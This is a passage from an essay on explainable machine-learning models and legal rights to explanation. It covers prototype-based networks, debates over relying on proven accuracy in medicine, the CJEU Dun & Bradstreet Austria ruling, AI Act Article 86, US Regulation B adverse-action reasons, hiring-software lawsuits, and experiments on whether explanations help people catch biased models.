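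Another design compares parts of a new image with stored examples. In Rudin's illustration, a network identifies a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The network calculates its answer from the weighted similarities, so they are not an explanation added afterwards. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, and a person may not see why it rates two patches as similar.

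Barnett and colleagues (2021) built a network that uses stored examples to judge whether breast lesions are malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and the researchers penalised the network during training for relying on anything else. By Grote's account, its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. He thinks it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have compared, and whether a built-in highlight reflects the network's reasoning more faithfully than one added afterwards.

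### Is proven reliability enough?

Some philosophers think medicine doesn't need readable models. London (2019) argues that doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show they help, and that models should meet the same standard. Choosing a less accurate model because it is readable could leave diseases undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma (2021) hold that a doctor can justifiably trust an opaque system if experts have properly validated it.

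Grote replies that a model's accuracy doesn't carry over to new places as well as a drug's effect does. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but it couldn't grade many of the images at a Thai hospital with poor lighting.

Buijsman adds that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they mostly kept their own answer. In another experiment, 181 recruiters assessed candidates less well with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

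These results weaken the case for relying on accuracy, but they don't show that readable models would do better. Buijsman reports that standard explanations, such as feature scores, made little or no difference to how well people used a system's advice. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the advice easy to check did help.

The pneumonia case is better evidence for readable models. Testing the neural network on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the patients with asthma would have had intensive care too. A clinical trial might have exposed it, but only by sending some patients with asthma home.

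## What do people gain from a legal right to an explanation?

A loan applicant who is turned down can't inspect the lender's model or replace it with one that people can understand, but in Europe and the United States the law often entitles her to reasons. How much this right helps her depends on whether the reasons must be true and what she can do with them.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

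The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, whom the judges call CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, but according to the Austrian court that later heard the case, the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite.

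In October 2019, another Austrian court had already found that the company had not explained itself properly. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, declined because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. CK sued again, and the new court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value each factor had received in her case, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

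The Court of Justice, which the Austrian judges had asked for guidance, ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people would understand neither. The complexity of the company's model doesn't excuse it from this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone how much the result would have changed if the data about her had been different.

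The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to the calculation the company used, so a plausible account of some other calculation would break the law. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it arrived at the profile that led to the refusal, and why that profile differed from the score it sent to CK.

But the ruling does not give CK everything on the expert's list, so she may be unable to check the explanation herself. If a company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This is a sensible compromise because someone independent can compare the explanation with the model, but it only works if the authority or court has the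 expertise to do so.

The two requirements can also conflict, because a short account of a complicated model has to leave things out, and the ruling does not settle which omissions are acceptable. A counterfactual can be both short and true. The lender that deleted ethnicity could tell an applicant that living outside the district would have lowered her predicted loss by 1.5. She would learn which input to question, but not that the district stands in for her ethnic group.

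The right is also slow to use. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK's first victory, and the case then had to go back to Vienna, because the Court interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a second right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring, screening job applicants, school and university admissions, and the triage of emergency patients.

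In practice, the AI Act differs from the GDPR when a person makes the final decision. The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that the AI Act applies to any use of a system's output that could materially influence the result. A recruiter who reads a model's ranking before choosing candidates could therefore owe an explanation under the AI Act even if the GDPR right did not apply.

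The gap between the two laws has narrowed. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, published an argument that the new right may have limited effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the old one.

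Article 86 doesn't expressly require an explanation to be accurate. The European consumer organisation BEUC's position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the standard from CK's case should carry over, since both laws protect fundamental rights and call for meaningful explanations. That is a reasonable reading, but it is a campaign group's argument, not a ruling. BEUC wants official guidelines to adopt this standard, and warns that without guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline when they refuse a request for an explanation.

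People will probably struggle to use the right in Article 86 before December 2027, even though it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The article covers only systems that the law classifies as high-risk, and in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, including the classification rules. For the uses that Article 86 covers, such as lending and hiring, the postponed rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The regulation did not change the start date of Article 86 itself.

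Another provision may delay the right further. High-risk systems that were on the market before the new date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would allow a bank to introduce a scoring system in November 2027, leave its design unchanged, and owe its customers no explanation under Article 86. Public authorities must bring systems intended for their use into compliance by 2 August 2030. The GDPR right has no such exception, so CK would still have had a case.

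### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on lending discrimination, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so faithfulness is a legal duty here too. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The regulation doesn't specify how many reasons a lender must give, though according to the interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help.

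A lender that uses a scoring system must still decide which reasons were the principal ones. The interpretation allows more than one method. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just qualified.

The lender's rule is 2x + 1.5p + 0.9q + 0.3, and the applicant has a debt of 0.9, lives in the district and shops at the chain. Among all applicants, the average debt is 0.5, half live in the district and half shop at the chain. Suppose that among those who just qualified, the average debt is 0.8, 10% live in the district and 20% shop at the chain. The table shows how much each factor adds to her predicted loss when she is compared with each group.

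| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Lives in the district | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Shops at the chain | 0.45 | 0.72 |

If the lender gives only one reason, it will be "debt" under the first method and "place of residence" under the second. The lender really did score both factors, so if it would rather not draw attention to the district, it can choose the first method and still appear to follow the law.

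An accurate letter can reveal even less when the lender uses the thirty weak proxies instead. If half of all applicants have each proxy, having all thirty raises an applicant's predicted loss by 1.35 relative to the average applicant's, while debt raises it by 0.80. A letter with four reasons would still list debt and three proxies and leave out the other 27.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they had to give specific and accurate reasons even when their algorithms were complex. A second circular, from 2023, warned them against ticking the nearest item on a sample form if it was not the true reason. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), along with many of the other guidance documents it had issued since 2011 (CFPB, 2025).

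The withdrawal did not change the regulation, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. But there is no longer an official statement that they can't use a model if they can't identify the reasons for its decisions.

A 2026 rule matters more for hidden factors. Regulation B had recognised *disparate impact*, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group, even unintentionally. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use this test under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. The rule's other two main changes narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three concerns the duty to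 give reasons.

The applicant may therefore still learn that the district counted against her, but be less able to use that information. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but a model can rely on the district without anyone intending it. Disparate impact was the part of lending law best suited to that situation. The consumer lawyers at NCLC describe the rule's interpretation of the Act as one the agency "asserts", and report that a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule.

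### Job applicants in court

American job applicants have no general federal right to learn why an employer rejected them. Three lawsuits show how applicants try to challenge automated hiring without that right.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from the software company Workday discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies this. In July 2024, a federal court in California let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The court did not decide in either order whether the tools discriminate.

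Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025. He alleges that its hiring software rejected him for about 150 jobs and disadvantaged Black applicants by using information such as postcodes and schools as proxies for race. If he is right, an explanation listing only the software's inputs would not have mentioned race.

The third suit is the closest to a claim for an explanation. Job seekers filed it in California in January 2026 against the hiring-software company Eightfold. They allege that Eightfold compiles information on applicants and scores how well each one matches a job, and that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the court agrees, applicants would be entitled to see the reports and dispute mistakes in them. The CFPB took a similar view of hiring scores in a 2024 circular, but it withdrew that too in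 May 2025, so the plaintiffs cannot rely on it.

Mobley and Harper have to argue from patterns of rejection because they can't see how the tools reached their results. A right to an explanation would give applicants like them a starting point for a claim, but they would still need data on other candidates to prove discrimination.

### Do explanations help people spot a bad model?

Explanations could also protect people indirectly, by helping the doctor or loan officer who uses the model notice when it is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The clinicians worked alone on some cases and saw an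 AI model's advice on others. The model was either a standard one or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the advice changed this, in percentage points.

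| AI advice | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased advice, and even that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, and clinicians trained to read heat maps might do better. But it doesn't support the idea that a hospital can safely use a doubtful model as long as doctors see its explanations.

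In Chan's experiment on allocating loans, people were willing to use an AI's predictions but avoided explanations that might reveal unfairness. Someone who earns money by following a prediction has a reason not to find out whether it is based on race or sex, because if it is, she has to choose between the money and her conscience.

This is a problem for any policy that only makes explanations available to lenders, and it is an argument for a legal duty. A lender that must send accurate reasons to every refused applicant has to find out what those reasons are, even if it doesn't want to know. BEUC makes the related argument that scrutiny discourages companies from using discriminatory criteria that would otherwise stay undisclosed. A duty to explain could therefore improve decisions even if few applicants read the letters, as long as companies look for the true reasons and someone checks that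 they have.

### When an explanation persuades people not to appeal

In a 2026 study of 859 UK adults, explanations increased trust in unfavourable court decisions and reduced people's desire to appeal.

An explanation that leads people to accept a decision can benefit them. Most people would rather know why a decision went against them, and an appeal with no prospect of success wastes their time and money. But an explanation can reassure people by being plausible, whether or not it gives the real reasons for the decision. If so, people will accept wrong decisions along with right ones.

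Suppose that a lender refuses 1,000 people, and that 100 of those refusals are mistakes. The table compares three invented situations.

| What refused applicants receive | Appeals against the 100 mistakes | Appeals against the 900 correct refusals | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| A plausible explanation that hides mistakes | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| A faithful explanation that exposes mistakes | 60 | 45 | 105 |

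Both kinds of explanation roughly halve the number of appeals, and the lender would see fewer complaints and probably more satisfied customers. But the plausible explanation also halves the number of mistakes people challenge, while the faithful one triples it. A regulator therefore can't use trust or the number of appeals to judge whether a right to an explanation is working. It would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and measure how many of the mistaken ones people had contested.

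Defenders of the right reply that even imperfect reasons help people contest errors. BEUC calls an explanation the minimum that consumers need to detect mistakes and seek redress. An applicant who reads in a letter that missed payments counted against her can check whether she missed any, even if the letter does not describe the whole model or rank the reasons correctly. A short, accurate statement of what raised Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS score might have let him show that the error on his form mattered.

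CK's case suggests that even an inaccurate explanation can be useful. Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, so the Austrian court could see that the score did not fit the refusal. The court would not have had that evidence if the company had sent nothing, or had sent a false explanation that fit the refusal.

The reply is convincing for errors the recipient can recognise, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed. But she can't tell from her own letter that a true reason is also a proxy, because she doesn't know how the lender treats people in other districts. The FCA's experiment with fictional credit applications showed that more detail about the model won't necessarily help her either.

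For refused applicants, the most useful disclosures are probably the data the lender held and a counterfactual that someone can test by rerunning the model. Finding a hidden factor is a job for an authority that can compare many people's results. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes that somewhat easier, because it allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also lets bodies that enforce equality law obtain a company's documentation under the Act through the market regulator, though much of that documentation won't be compulsory until the postponed rules take effect.
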